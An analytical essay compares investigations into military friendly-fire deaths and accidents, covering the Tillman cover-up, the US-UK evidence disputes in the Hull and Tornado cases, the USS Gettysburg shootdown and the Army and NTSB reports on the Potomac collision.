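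The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Bailey, ordered a command investigation the day after the shooting and gave the job to Captain Richard Scott, an officer in his own battalion. Nixon confirmed the appointment in writing. Scott had conducted about ten earlier investigations, all into lost or damaged government property. In about two weeks he concluded that friendly fire had probably killed Tillman, and blamed poor communication, human error and poor control of fire.

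Nixon rejected Scott's draft as incomplete. He thought some of its conclusions lacked support, and his legal adviser thought Scott had not properly examined who was responsible for splitting the platoon. The inspector general later found more faults. Scott didn't visit the scene or interview everyone in the vehicle that had fired, and he had to question a major who outranked him. The platoon had also discussed the shooting as a group before he finished his interviews, so witnesses could have influenced one another's memories.

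On 8 May Nixon appointed his own executive officer, Lieutenant Colonel Ralph Kauzlarich, to start a new investigation. Kauzlarich finished on 16 May, confirming friendly fire and recommending disciplinary action against seven Rangers. But he reused statements Scott had taken for 18 of his 19 witness statements, putting further questions to 14 of the witnesses. Like Scott, he did not visit the scene, because he assumed Scott had. The inspector general faulted him for describing the size and positions of the enemy force without evidence in his file. Scott had put the distance between the vehicle and Tillman's position at under 100 metres. Kauzlarich put it at 200 and never addressed the difference.

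Neither Bailey nor Nixon had the authority to order these investigations. Abizaid should have convened the command investigation, and his headquarters had an unwritten procedure for doing so. Kensinger should have appointed a separate safety board from outside the regiment. Nobody at the Army's safety center heard about the suspected friendly fire until October 2004, after Marie Tillman had asked for a copy of a safety report that didn't exist. A safety board completed its report that December, long after the Rangers had destroyed most of the physical evidence.

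Under pressure from the family and members of Congress, Brownlee ordered another command investigation in November 2004. He assigned it to Kensinger, who appointed one of his subordinates, Brigadier General Gary Jones. Jones was to find out, among other things, when each level of command had learned of the friendly fire, which meant examining Kensinger's own conduct.

Jones investigated more thoroughly than Scott or Kauzlarich. He did over 60 interviews and took two of the soldiers involved back to the canyon. He confirmed that the crew of one vehicle had mistaken Tillman's group for the enemy, and that they could see his position for only four or five seconds. He found no reluctance to report the facts, and attributed the delay in telling the family to a wish to give them a complete account.

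The inspector general agreed with Jones about the shooting but faulted much of the rest of his investigation. Jones had interviewed only 26 of the 40 surviving Rangers from the two groups, and again missed one of the men in the vehicle that had fired. He interviewed the two soldiers whose names were on the Silver Star statements but never asked them whether the statements were accurate. He recommended new rules for keeping a dead soldier's clothing, although existing rules required it.

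Jones also accepted Kensinger's claim that he had not seen McChrystal's message before the memorial service. A staff officer had testified that he put a copy in Kensinger's briefing book before the service, but Jones did not ask anyone else on the staff about it. Jones later explained that the officer had not watched Kensinger read it. The inspector general found another officer who had handed Kensinger the message three days before the service and remembered Kensinger wishing that nobody had told him. Once Jones had reason to doubt Kensinger, the rules required him to take the matter to someone more senior.

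### The burned uniform

The Rangers burned Tillman's uniform, body armour and equipment vest. Joint military guidance required them to leave all clothing and damaged equipment on the body for the medical examiner. The men who burned them said the blood made the items a health hazard. The first sergeant, who burned the vest, added that he already knew friendly fire had killed Tillman and saw no reason to keep it. He said he had first offered the vest and uniform to Scott, who said he didn't need them.

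Other evidence disappeared. The first sergeant had found a heavy American bullet in the rock in front of Tillman and, in the vest, green-tipped bullet fragments that pointed to American ammunition. Nobody could later produce either. The unit destroyed a grenade with an apparent bullet hole in it, and washed Tillman's helmet and returned it to the supply clerk. Scott deleted his interview recordings after typing them up. No intact copy of his report survived, so the inspector general had to reconstruct it from fragments.

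Nixon ordered Rangers not to tell anyone outside the unit about the investigation. The medical examiner was already suspicious, because the bullet wounds in Tillman's forehead were too close together for a firefight at a distance. When the examiner sought more information through Army criminal investigators, the regiment's lawyer told them that there was an open investigation but did not mention friendly fire. A more senior lawyer praised the way the regiment's lawyer had handled the request. Scott also kept the suspicion of friendly fire from the examiner when asking him for a copy of the autopsy. The examiner could not complete his final report until 22 July.

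The eyewitness accounts were strong enough to support the finding of friendly fire, and the lost evidence would not have changed it. That evidence might have shown more definitely which weapon killed Tillman, and so perhaps who fired it. Jones could say only that the rounds were probably American and of one of two calibres. The Army also could not use the lost evidence to answer the family's suspicions.

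### The inspector general and Congress

Tillman's father objected to Jones's findings, and in June 2005 the Army's inspector general asked the Pentagon's inspector general for an independent review. The Pentagon office was outside the Army's chain of command but still inside the Department of Defense. Requests from the Army, Congress and the family shaped the review's scope. The office interviewed 106 witnesses and delivered the review in March 2007.

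The New York Sun's *General Faces Demotion over Tillman Death* reports that the review and a parallel criminal investigation blamed nine officers, four of them generals, for the false information but found no deliberate cover-up. The inspector general's own finding on Nixon was narrower. He found too little evidence of an improper motive for delaying the news to the family, and noted that Nixon had told his superiors about the suspicion within two days. He also concluded that Kensinger had misled both Jones and the inspector general's investigators.

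In March 2006, the inspector general had asked the Army's Criminal Investigation Command to conduct the parallel investigation. Its investigators belonged to the Army but not to Tillman's regiment. They took two eyewitnesses and laboratory specialists to the canyon, re-enacted the shooting and analysed bullet trajectories. They concluded, and the inspector general agreed, that nobody had committed negligent homicide or aggravated assault, because the crew reasonably believed they were returning enemy fire.

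The Army then asked General William Wallace, one of its most senior officers, to decide on discipline. Wallace sanctioned seven officers. He found that Kensinger had made three false statements, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Results of Further Review of Reports*. The Army secretary, Pete Geren, formally censured Kensinger, who had since retired. CBS News' *Retired Gen. Censured In Tillman Cover-Up* reports that Kensinger denied lying to investigators.

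The House oversight committee started its own investigation in April 2007. Its members set its scope and answered to nobody in the Pentagon. They complained that neither the inspector general nor the criminal investigators had examined what Rumsfeld and Myers did. The inspector general's office had also not tried to find out whose computers were used to alter the Silver Star statements.

The committee read more than 31,000 Defense Department documents and about 1,500 pages from the White House. On 23 April 2004, the day the news broke, White House staff sent or received nearly 200 emails about Tillman. The committee found no White House email that discussed the friendly fire. Rumsfeld and the White House officials it interviewed could not remember when they had learned of it. The committee concluded that it could not assign responsibility for the false story. It was fully independent of the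 Pentagon, but that was of limited use three years later, when officials could say they had forgotten.

### Blunders or a cover-up

Deseret News' *General censured in Tillman cover up* reports that Geren denied a cover-up but admitted "an incredible number of mistakes". Tillman's family believed there was one and that it reached Rumsfeld. Kevin Tillman told Congress that the enemy-fire story was "utter fiction". He thought it was meant to distract the public from the fighting in Fallujah and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

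The family had good grounds for suspicion. Officers who knew about the friendly fire approved misleading award papers, and others kept the friendly fire from the medical examiner. In his message, McChrystal was more concerned with what the President might say than with what the family believed. The House committee did not accept that the false account was an oversight, because someone had to invent details that the soldiers present knew were untrue.

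On the other hand, officers ordered an investigation within a day, reported their suspicion of friendly fire to higher headquarters, and replaced an inadequate report with another that reached the same conclusion. Officers who wanted to hide the truth would have been unlikely to do these things. Tom Davis, the committee's senior Republican, agreed that officials had been careless and incompetent, but argued that this did not prove a conspiracy. He also thought people would naturally forget, after several years, exactly when they had heard something.

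Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cover-up. Officers certainly withheld the truth from the family on purpose, and there is strong evidence that Kensinger lied about it. There is much less evidence of a coordinated plan to hide the truth permanently, or of an order from the White House. Missing emails and poor memories don't prove there was such an order, but they make it hard to rule out.

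Specialist Jesse Buryj died in Iraq two weeks after Tillman. The Army blamed the enemy for Buryj's death too and awarded him a Bronze Star. His parents waited nine months to learn that it was friendly fire. Buryj was not a celebrity, so the Army could evidently act this way without a famous athlete to protect or exploit. This is only one case, but it suggests that Tillman's fame may have brought the truth out sooner.

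Many separate decisions can produce this outcome without a plot. Nixon said he wanted the family to hear a full account from the Army rather than a partial one from the press. His secrecy kept the news from the personnel staff, so they never told the casualty office, which never told the family. McChrystal assumed the family already knew, because Kevin served in the same platoon. Another general who received McChrystal's message assumed the normal chain of command would handle it. The people who made the last edits to the citation were far from the canyon and would not have known the nature of Tillman's wounds.

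These officers also had similar incentives. Anyone who spoke to the family too early might get the facts wrong and be blamed personally, while responsibility for waiting was spread across several headquarters. And since the family did not know about the investigation, they had no reason to find the Army's silence suspicious. These incentives would explain why so many of the errors favoured the Army, although they do not excuse Kensinger's false statements. Telling the family was an obvious option at the time. Kensinger's deputy, Brigadier General Howard Yellen, recalled urging him before the memorial service to tell them that the Army suspected friendly fire and was investigating.

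### New rules

The Army changed its rules before the inspector general had finished. Its casualty regulation of April 2006 clarified how a unit must inform the family when it suspects friendly fire. The Army also required commanders at all levels to be trained in casualty notification. That December, a new awards regulation prohibited officials from approving a posthumous medal for valour while a friendly-fire investigation was pending, and required them to review the completed report before approving one.

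The Army made fewer changes to the way it investigates. The new casualty regulation allowed the officer who orders an inquiry to appoint either one investigator or a board of at least three. The inspector general recommended that Abizaid's former headquarters put its procedure for friendly-fire investigations in writing.

There is little evidence that the changes worked. The Army first blamed the enemy for the Ramadi rooftop deaths of February 2007, ten months after the new casualty regulation. The new rules mainly concern what happens after the first report, so this doesn't prove that the regulation failed.

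But most of the conduct that caused trouble in the Tillman case already broke the rules in 2004. The Army was supposed to tell families about an investigation within 30 days, and every commander in Tillman's chain of command testified that he had not known this. Training may therefore help more than rewriting the regulations. The ban on early medals looks more useful, since it would have stopped Brownlee from approving the Silver Star when he did. But it works only if someone tells the awards office about the investigation, which nobody did in April 2004.

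## British deaths under American fire in Iraq, 2003

Except for the House committee, everyone who investigated Pat Tillman's death worked for the US military or the Department of Defense. American forces also killed three British servicemen in the opening days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and both governments investigated those deaths. The American military shared a good deal of evidence with British officers but was much less willing to share it with a British coroner.

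A coroner in England is an independent official who investigates violent deaths, including those of soldiers whose bodies come home from abroad. The coroner hears evidence at a public inquest, where the family can question witnesses. The armed forces ran their own boards of inquiry, in which officers examined an incident in private, without apportioning blame, and reported to the Ministry of Defence.

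### The attack on Matty Hull's convoy

On 28 March 2003, the pilots of two American A-10 ground-attack aircraft saw a British armoured convoy near Basra. The vehicles carried orange panels to mark them as friendly. The pilots noticed the orange, but had been assured that there were no friendly forces in the area. After about five minutes they decided the vehicles were Iraqi rocket launchers, and attacked twice. They called off a third attack when they learned of their mistake. The attacks killed Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull, 25, and wounded four other soldiers.

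The American inquiry called the shooting a tragic accident. The US classified its report as secret, but a Pentagon spokesman later summarised it for the Los Angeles Times (*Soldier's death under U.S. fire called criminal*). He said the pilots had "followed applicable procedures" and believed they were attacking the enemy.

The British Army's board blamed poor communications, limited training, confusing markings on the British vehicles, one pilot's heavy workload and too little time for the two forces to complete their liaison. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, it also found that the pilots had broken procedure by not seeking clearance from controllers on the ground. The two inquiries therefore reached different conclusions about whether the pilots had followed procedure, although British officers had taken part in the American one.

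The board waited for the American report, which arrived in December 2003, and finished about five months later. Publication took another 20 months because British officials were trying to persuade the US to declassify its report. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists the delays in all four British inquiries into friendly-fire deaths during the invasion.

| Incident in March 2003 | Whose fire | Months to finish the inquiry | Further months to publish it |
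|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado aircraft, 22 March | American | 12 | 2 |
| Challenger tank, 25 March | British | 28 | 4 |
| Hull's convoy, 28 March | American | 14 | 20 |
| Royal Marines' landing craft, 30 March | British | 8 | 26 |

The ministry's target for finishing an inquiry was 14 weeks. The public waited longest for the landing-craft report, which involved no American secrets, because the Royal Navy had not known that it was supposed to publish the report. The dead marine's family received that report within weeks, but Hull's family heard nothing of the findings of the board that investigated his death until October 2005.

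### The cockpit recording

The US had given the Ministry of Defence a video from one of the A-10s, with the pilots' radio conversation, for the board of inquiry. Press Gazette's *Coroner agrees not to show Sun video at inquest* reports that officials told Hull's family no recording existed. Hull's widow, Susan, said officials later admitted there was one but claimed it was damaged and unusable, according to The Spectator. The ministry said it had told the family that some classified material was missing, without specifying what, and had never meant to mislead them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

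These accounts are hard to reconcile. Even on the ministry's version, the family could not ask for a recording they had never heard of.

The Iraq Inquiry, a public inquiry into Britain's part in the war, found that officials had shown the recording to the coroner, Andrew Walker, because they mistakenly believed it belonged to Britain. On 1 February 2007 Walker said he wanted to play it in open court. The next day the ministry had the inquest adjourned so that it could consult the Americans.

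*The Sun* put the leaked recording on its website on 6 February. Pentagon sources had said that the US would not release it, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon releases video of deadly friendly-fire attack on British convoy* reports that the Pentagon authorised its release within hours of the leak. Even then, the US wanted only the coroner, the family and a ministry representative to see it. Walker reluctantly agreed not to play it in court, although it was already online.

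Officially, the recording was kept secret to protect American forces. David Johnson, the deputy head of the US embassy in London, said the US would declassify it if the military decided that this would not put forces at risk, according to The Namibian's *US ‘friendly fire’ video unearthed*.

Johnson's other concerns emerged in meetings with Harriet Harman, the minister responsible for coroners. A British official noted that the Americans worried about what material they might have to hand over and about civil lawsuits against soldiers who testified. Johnson also feared setting a precedent for other countries. These worries were reasonable. When Harman asked what Britain would do if an American inquest wanted British witnesses, the Ministry of Defence replied that it had no formal process and would decide case by case.

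The Americans also thought they had already been helpful. They had supplied a redacted report, but no witnesses, for Walker's earlier inquest into the death of Terry Lloyd, a British television journalist killed in Iraq. Walker ruled the American material inadmissible because he could not question the people who had made the statements. Johnson told Harman he was disappointed that Walker had rejected the material.

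For the Hull inquest, Walker asked for at least an unredacted copy of the American report and someone to explain it. In February 2007, Gordon England, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, refused to provide the report, to let Walker contact the pilots, or to send an official to answer questions about their training. He agreed only to reconsider sending officials who had not been involved in the incident.

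### What the inquest could decide

On 16 March 2007, Walker ruled that the killing was unlawful. JURIST's *UK coroner rules US 2003 Iraq ‘friendly fire’ attack that killed soldier* (2007) quotes him calling the attack "an assault" for which "there was no lawful reason". He thought the pilots should have flown lower to identify the convoy, and did not accept that they had made an honest mistake. The ruling did not bind the American military. The New York Sun's *Pentagon Refuses Further Discipline in ‘Friendly Fire’ Flap* reported that the Pentagon had already said it would take no further action against the pilots. Susan Hull did not want a prosecution, but told reporters that the US government had "badly let down" her family, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Friendly-fire death was criminal act, coroner rules* (2007).

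The British board had already found that the pilots did not seek clearance. The recording added their exact words and timing. HarpGamer's *US A-10 friendly fire on UK armour*, a forum post that reproduces a newspaper's transcript, gives the time of each remark. One pilot asks the other whether he can see "the orange things" on top of the vehicles. Eight seconds later, a controller on the ground asks the first pilot to switch, apparently to another radio channel. Five seconds after that, the pilot says he is starting his attack. The controller begins, "Tell you what", but the pilots talk to each other and carry on. The guns fire 45 seconds after the question about the orange things.

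Some of the recording helps the pilots. It shows that they tried to identify the vehicles, received false reassurance, and were distraught when they learned they had hit British troops. One of them wept. The other evidence in the recording is more ambiguous. The remark "We're in jail, dude" could be an admission that they had broken the rules, or just a horrified man's first thought.

The recording did not establish whether the pilots had broken their own rules. Walker asked for the American rules of engagement, which set out when troops may open fire, and for the pilots' training records. He received neither and had to rely on the British rules and a written clarification of the American ones. His copy of the American report was also missing 11 lines, which Susan Hull publicly asked President Bush to release. Walker said he believed that "the full facts have not yet come to light".

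Paul Smythe, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, thought critics had judged the pilots too harshly and found it difficult to call them culpable. In RUSI's *US-UK Friendly Fire Incident*, he explained that ground controllers no longer had to approve every attack, and that aircraft could fire freely within designated areas. The pilots were looking at small shapes from over 10,000 feet, expected to find rocket launchers and had little training in recognising British vehicles.

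He did not establish which rules applied to this attack. But if he was right about the procedures, Walker may have been unfair to the pilots, and the American government was withholding the documents that could have cleared them.

The Pentagon spokesman said the US had shared all its information with the British military authorities. That may well be true, but it did not help Walker, the coroner, much. British officers could not publish the evidence without American permission, and Walker, who was free to publish his conclusions, could not see all of it. His inquest drew attention to the recording and gave the family a verdict they welcomed, but most of what he learned about the American side came from a British official's mistake or from what the US chose to send him.

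### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Six days before Hull's death, the American crew of a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and a computer to identify incoming threats and missiles to shoot them down. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

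The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically through their identification friend or foe (IFF) system, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

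The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot system and how its crew used it. The computer's criteria were much broader than the known threat from Iraq required, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew also had poor information about what else was in the sky.

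The identification system failed on both sides. The battery could send an encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft could answer. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the encrypted system successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. A single answer to the Patriot's encrypted query would have prevented the shooting.

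The main public account from the American side is far less specific. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, released a short summary of its review of the Patriot's performance, but the full report remained classified. The summary discusses the shootdown of the Tornado together with two other friendly-fire incidents, without naming the aircraft. It says there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

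But the American committee mostly agreed with the RAF on the general causes. It called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that operators were trained to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching those flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The committee recommended giving operators more control.

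Neither account reads like an attempt to shift the blame to an ally. The RAF board admitted that the British aircraft was faulty and that its crew had misleading instructions about flying without IFF. The Americans were, if anything, harsher about the wider problem. The Ministry of Defence said the shooting resulted from "unique circumstances", according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Defense Science Board said the poor performance of the encrypted identification system was "not exactly a surprise", since it had shown up in many training exercises. Another Patriot crew also mistook a friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile and killed one person. Neither document says who was responsible for the missing codes.

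The RAF board worked in parallel with the US Army's investigators, who gave it access to American witness statements. The board also had the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder. It praised the Americans' "excellent co-operation", although trouble converting their technical data contributed to the delay.

Control of the evidence probably explains some of the difference between the two cases, and it is also an issue with car makers that keep their own crash data. Other explanations are plausible too. The Tornado inquiry mostly found fault with software, training and equipment, which may have made the Americans more willing to help, whereas in Hull's case two identifiable pilots faced public accusations and possibly lawsuits. The families of the Tornado's crew also asked for privacy, and the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* says that, at their request, the ministry would release no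 further details, so officials faced less pressure to disclose anything awkward. Two cases are too few to show how much each explanation matters.

### Reasons to keep evidence private

Armies have good reasons to keep some evidence from investigators who work in public. For example, an enemy who learns the rules of engagement knows when pilots may fire and can exploit that. *The Spectator* accepted that careless disclosure could endanger future operations, but thought the case for releasing the Hull recording was "overwhelming".

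The leak had left little to protect, so the quick release that followed doesn't prove that the recording was harmless. A better comparison is the A-10 attack on American Marines on 23 March 2003. The US military published its investigation of that attack in March 2004, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released*. The investigators could not determine whose fire had killed ten of the 18 Marines who died in the battle. The military could therefore publish an inquiry into an A-10 attack within a year, even if some details of the Hull case were more sensitive.

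Smythe also defended the Ministry of Defence for refusing to release a recording that belonged to another government. If the US had expected Britain to publish it, the British board might never have received it.

In March 2007, a ministry official defended the boards of inquiry by arguing that witnesses "might be more candid", which is also the argument for confidential American safety investigations. The official gave no evidence for this and had been asked for "positive points" in support of the existing system. Still, the High Court accepted a similar argument in a later civilian case.

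That case concerned a plane that crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing eleven people. A coroner wanted the cockpit video used by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the civil body that investigates crashes. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2022) explains that the court refused because it feared that routine disclosure would discourage people from helping investigators, and that some might refuse to install cockpit cameras or turn them on. To get the video, the coroner needed credible evidence that the original investigation was "incomplete, flawed or deficient".

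This reasoning applies less well to Hull's death. The civil investigators at Shoreham were not examining the conduct of their own colleagues, and an air force can presumably order its pilots to leave their cameras on. Walker also had more reason for doubt, because the American and British reports differed and the Americans had redacted whole pages of theirs.

The Ministry of Defence changed its disclosure rules in May 2007. It would publish the main part of each board's report, and coroners would continue to receive complete, unredacted copies. But the rules did not cover reports containing information that Britain did not own, so a coroner investigating another death like Hull's would still have needed American permission to use American evidence.

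## American military investigations published in 2025 and 2026

The Tillman and Hull cases are more than twenty years old, and the American and British militaries have both changed their rules since. Three recent American investigations give some idea of whether behaviour has changed too. They concern a US Navy cruiser's mistaken shootdown of a fighter jet, a midair collision near Washington, and an Iranian drone strike in Kuwait. Only the shootdown was friendly fire. The collision is useful because a civilian agency also investigated it, and the drone strike is useful because soldiers' sworn statements reached the press along with the Army's conclusions.

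### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, an F/A-18 Super Hornet was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when its two crew saw the cruiser Gettysburg, one of the carrier's escorts, launch a missile. They thought it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit the jet. A minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile. The Houthis, the Iran-backed Yemeni force that the strike group had attacked hours earlier, were firing such missiles at the ships that night.

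US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the loss the same day. It described "an apparent case of friendly fire", named the Gettysburg and ruled out hostile fire, according to the statement reprinted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024). By contrast, the Army took five weeks to tell the public that Pat Tillman's death was an apparent case of friendly fire.

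Central Command could hardly have hidden the loss of the jet, since the whole carrier would have known that it was missing, but the second missile was easier to leave out. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) points out that the command's first statement mentioned only the aircraft that the cruiser had shot down. Whoever wrote the statement may not have heard about the near miss yet, although the crew of the second jet had landed and certainly knew. DW's early report, *Two US pilots shot down by 'friendly fire' over Red Sea* (2024), made the harmless mistake of saying that the jet had just taken off, probably because Central Command had described it as "flying off" the carrier.

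Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the command investigation. His investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain most. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). He had lost track of what was in the sky, and his team could not help him recover. But other sailors and officers in the strike group had enough information and time to stop him. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigators also thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot.

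Much of the equipment that should have prevented the mistake was faulty. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes repeated failures of Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, including an outage of about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF had been faulty for weeks, and IFF had also failed on the British Tornado in 2003. The sailors on watch did not know about the cruiser's fault, because nobody had properly reported it up the chain of command.

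The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the strike group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had been back in the Red Sea for three days. Its crew took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, and believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation's report, criticised himself too, writing that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. No senior officer in the Tillman case volunteered anything similar in an official report. His admission also shows a weakness in the arrangement, because the officer approving the report was partly responsible for the events it described.

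The Navy published the report on 4 December 2025, more than eleven months after the shootdown, together with three others about accidents on the same deployment. The four British inquiries of 2003 all took longer.

The Navy's press release was milder than the investigation. The summary of the shootdown in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and the cruiser crew's failure to back each other up, but leaves out the faulty equipment and the verdict on the captain. Officials discussed both with reporters that day. They said the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the fleet's air-defence software.

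The public version was the most heavily redacted of the four reports. The Navy removed many of the conclusions, everyone's name, and any punishments. One official told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Kirk Lippold, a retired officer who commanded the USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, argued that the public and Congress needed to know who had been held accountable.

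The redactions leave unclear what happened even to the captain, though there is some case for protecting junior sailors' names. Air Force Times reported that the Navy had relieved Captain Justin Hodges of command in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had left after a standard two-year tour. In the Navy, "relieved" can mean dismissal or a routine handover, so outsiders can't tell whether the officer whom investigators blamed most lost his job because of the incident.

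Some of the story had come out earlier without the Navy's permission, after one of the pilots wrote an account for squadron mates and someone else posted it on social media. The investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or holding anyone accountable. The investigators chose to reprint parts of the pilot's account in their report.

The Gettysburg case counts against the older pattern on the main point. The military called the shootdown friendly fire on the first day, and its own investigators criticised people at several ranks. But the public learned first about the shootdown, which was impossible to hide, and the official account of the near miss came much later. The Navy could probably have redacted both the near miss and the fact that the cruiser had tracked a third friendly jet without firing, but it eventually disclosed them.

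Three American F-15E fighters were reportedly lost to friendly fire in March 2026, an obvious case to compare with the Gettysburg. The loss of aircraft would be hard to conceal in either case, so a more informative test is how much the military discloses about the decisions that led to the shooting.

### How the NTSB investigated the Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, and both fell into the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. The soldiers were on a training flight with night-vision goggles.

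The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the investigation because one of the aircraft was civilian. People who want an investigation board for AI often cite the NTSB as a model.

The NTSB takes legal custody of the wreckage and flight recorders, and their owners need its permission to examine or remove them. In this case it recovered wreckage with help from the Navy's salvage office, according to its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. The board cannot legally publish cockpit sound recordings, but it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. A similar arrangement might have satisfied both sides in the Hull inquest.

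Much of the technical knowledge comes from the organisations under investigation. The NTSB can invite airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies to be "parties", which lend specialists to its investigative groups. There were 13 of these groups in this case, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an article for the pilots' union. The parties help establish the facts and may submit their own view of the cause, but they do not write the conclusions. The NTSB's staff draft the analysis, and the board's members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party in the investigation.

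Federal law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence, although they can use investigators' factual reports. This gives the parties less reason to fight over the wording of the conclusions. They still have an interest in the outcome, and the board still depends on manufacturers' engineers to explain their aircraft.

The NTSB also released information during its investigation. It issued urgent safety recommendations on 7 March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision, and a preliminary report four days later. It opened a public hearing in July, voted on the cause in January 2026 and planned to release the full report on 17 February. After a newspaper article made allegations about the accident in April 2025, the Army asked the public not to speculate before the NTSB had finished (U.S. Army, *Army statement regarding tragic mid-air collision on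 Jan. 29, 2025*, 2025). That request was reasonable only because a body outside the Army was going to publish its findings.

### The Army's report on the same collision

The Army finished its own report in May 2026 but released it only on 8 October, after months of pressure from the victims' families. The families gave the press a copy a few hours before the Army published it. Skores (2026), in *Army investigation into deadly midair collision made public after months of pressure*, describes a 50-page document, while the NTSB's report ran to nearly 400 pages.

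The Associated Press article *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that the Army largely agreed with the NTSB, though the civilian investigation was broader. Both found that the helicopter route was badly designed. It left as little as 75 feet of vertical space between a helicopter and a landing jet, which was too little given the known errors in a Black Hawk's altimeter. Both also found that the crew had missed parts of two radio messages. The Army and the NTSB differed more over which failures mattered most.

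| Subject | NTSB | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, ignored warnings and relied too much on pilots seeing each other | Safeguards failed at every level, but the two broken radio messages mattered most |
| Air traffic controller | Had too much to do, because he was handling helicopters and airliners together | Gave incomplete warnings and used non-standard terms |
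| Helicopter's altitude | The crew flew above the published limit, and the helicopter was nearly 100 feet higher than its instruments showed | The Army had not dealt with problems that produced inaccurate altitude data |
| Missing location signal | The brigade's procedure was not to broadcast on missions | Improper maintenance had stopped the equipment from broadcasting |
| Warnings before the crash | The Army's safety system could not consistently spot and act on signs of danger | A working group with the FAA did not discuss near misses or airspace violations |

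FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* includes the NTSB's formal statement of the cause, which concerns the FAA and the air traffic system. The NTSB lists the Army's failings as contributing factors. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* also lists the broken radio message as a contributing factor. By contrast, the lieutenant general who wrote the Army's report called the two broken messages "the most salient contributing factor", according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026).

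The NTSB's account of those messages is more awkward for the Army because it found that the helicopter's own crew blocked part of one. Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to a different runway, but poor reception cut out that word. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet. They missed part of that instruction because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, almost certainly by accident.

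The instructor pilot told the controller both times that he had the jet in sight. It was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south in the dark, and he may have been looking at another. A clearer message might have corrected him, so the Army's emphasis is reasonable. But pilots often miss a word on the radio, and a safe route should leave enough space between aircraft to allow for that.

The two investigations also treated the controller differently. The Army criticized his messages, perhaps rightly, while Homendy explained the conditions he was working in. At one point he had 12 aircraft on his frequency, and he later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten. The tower had enough staff for someone else to handle the helicopters, but the supervisor had kept the two jobs combined.

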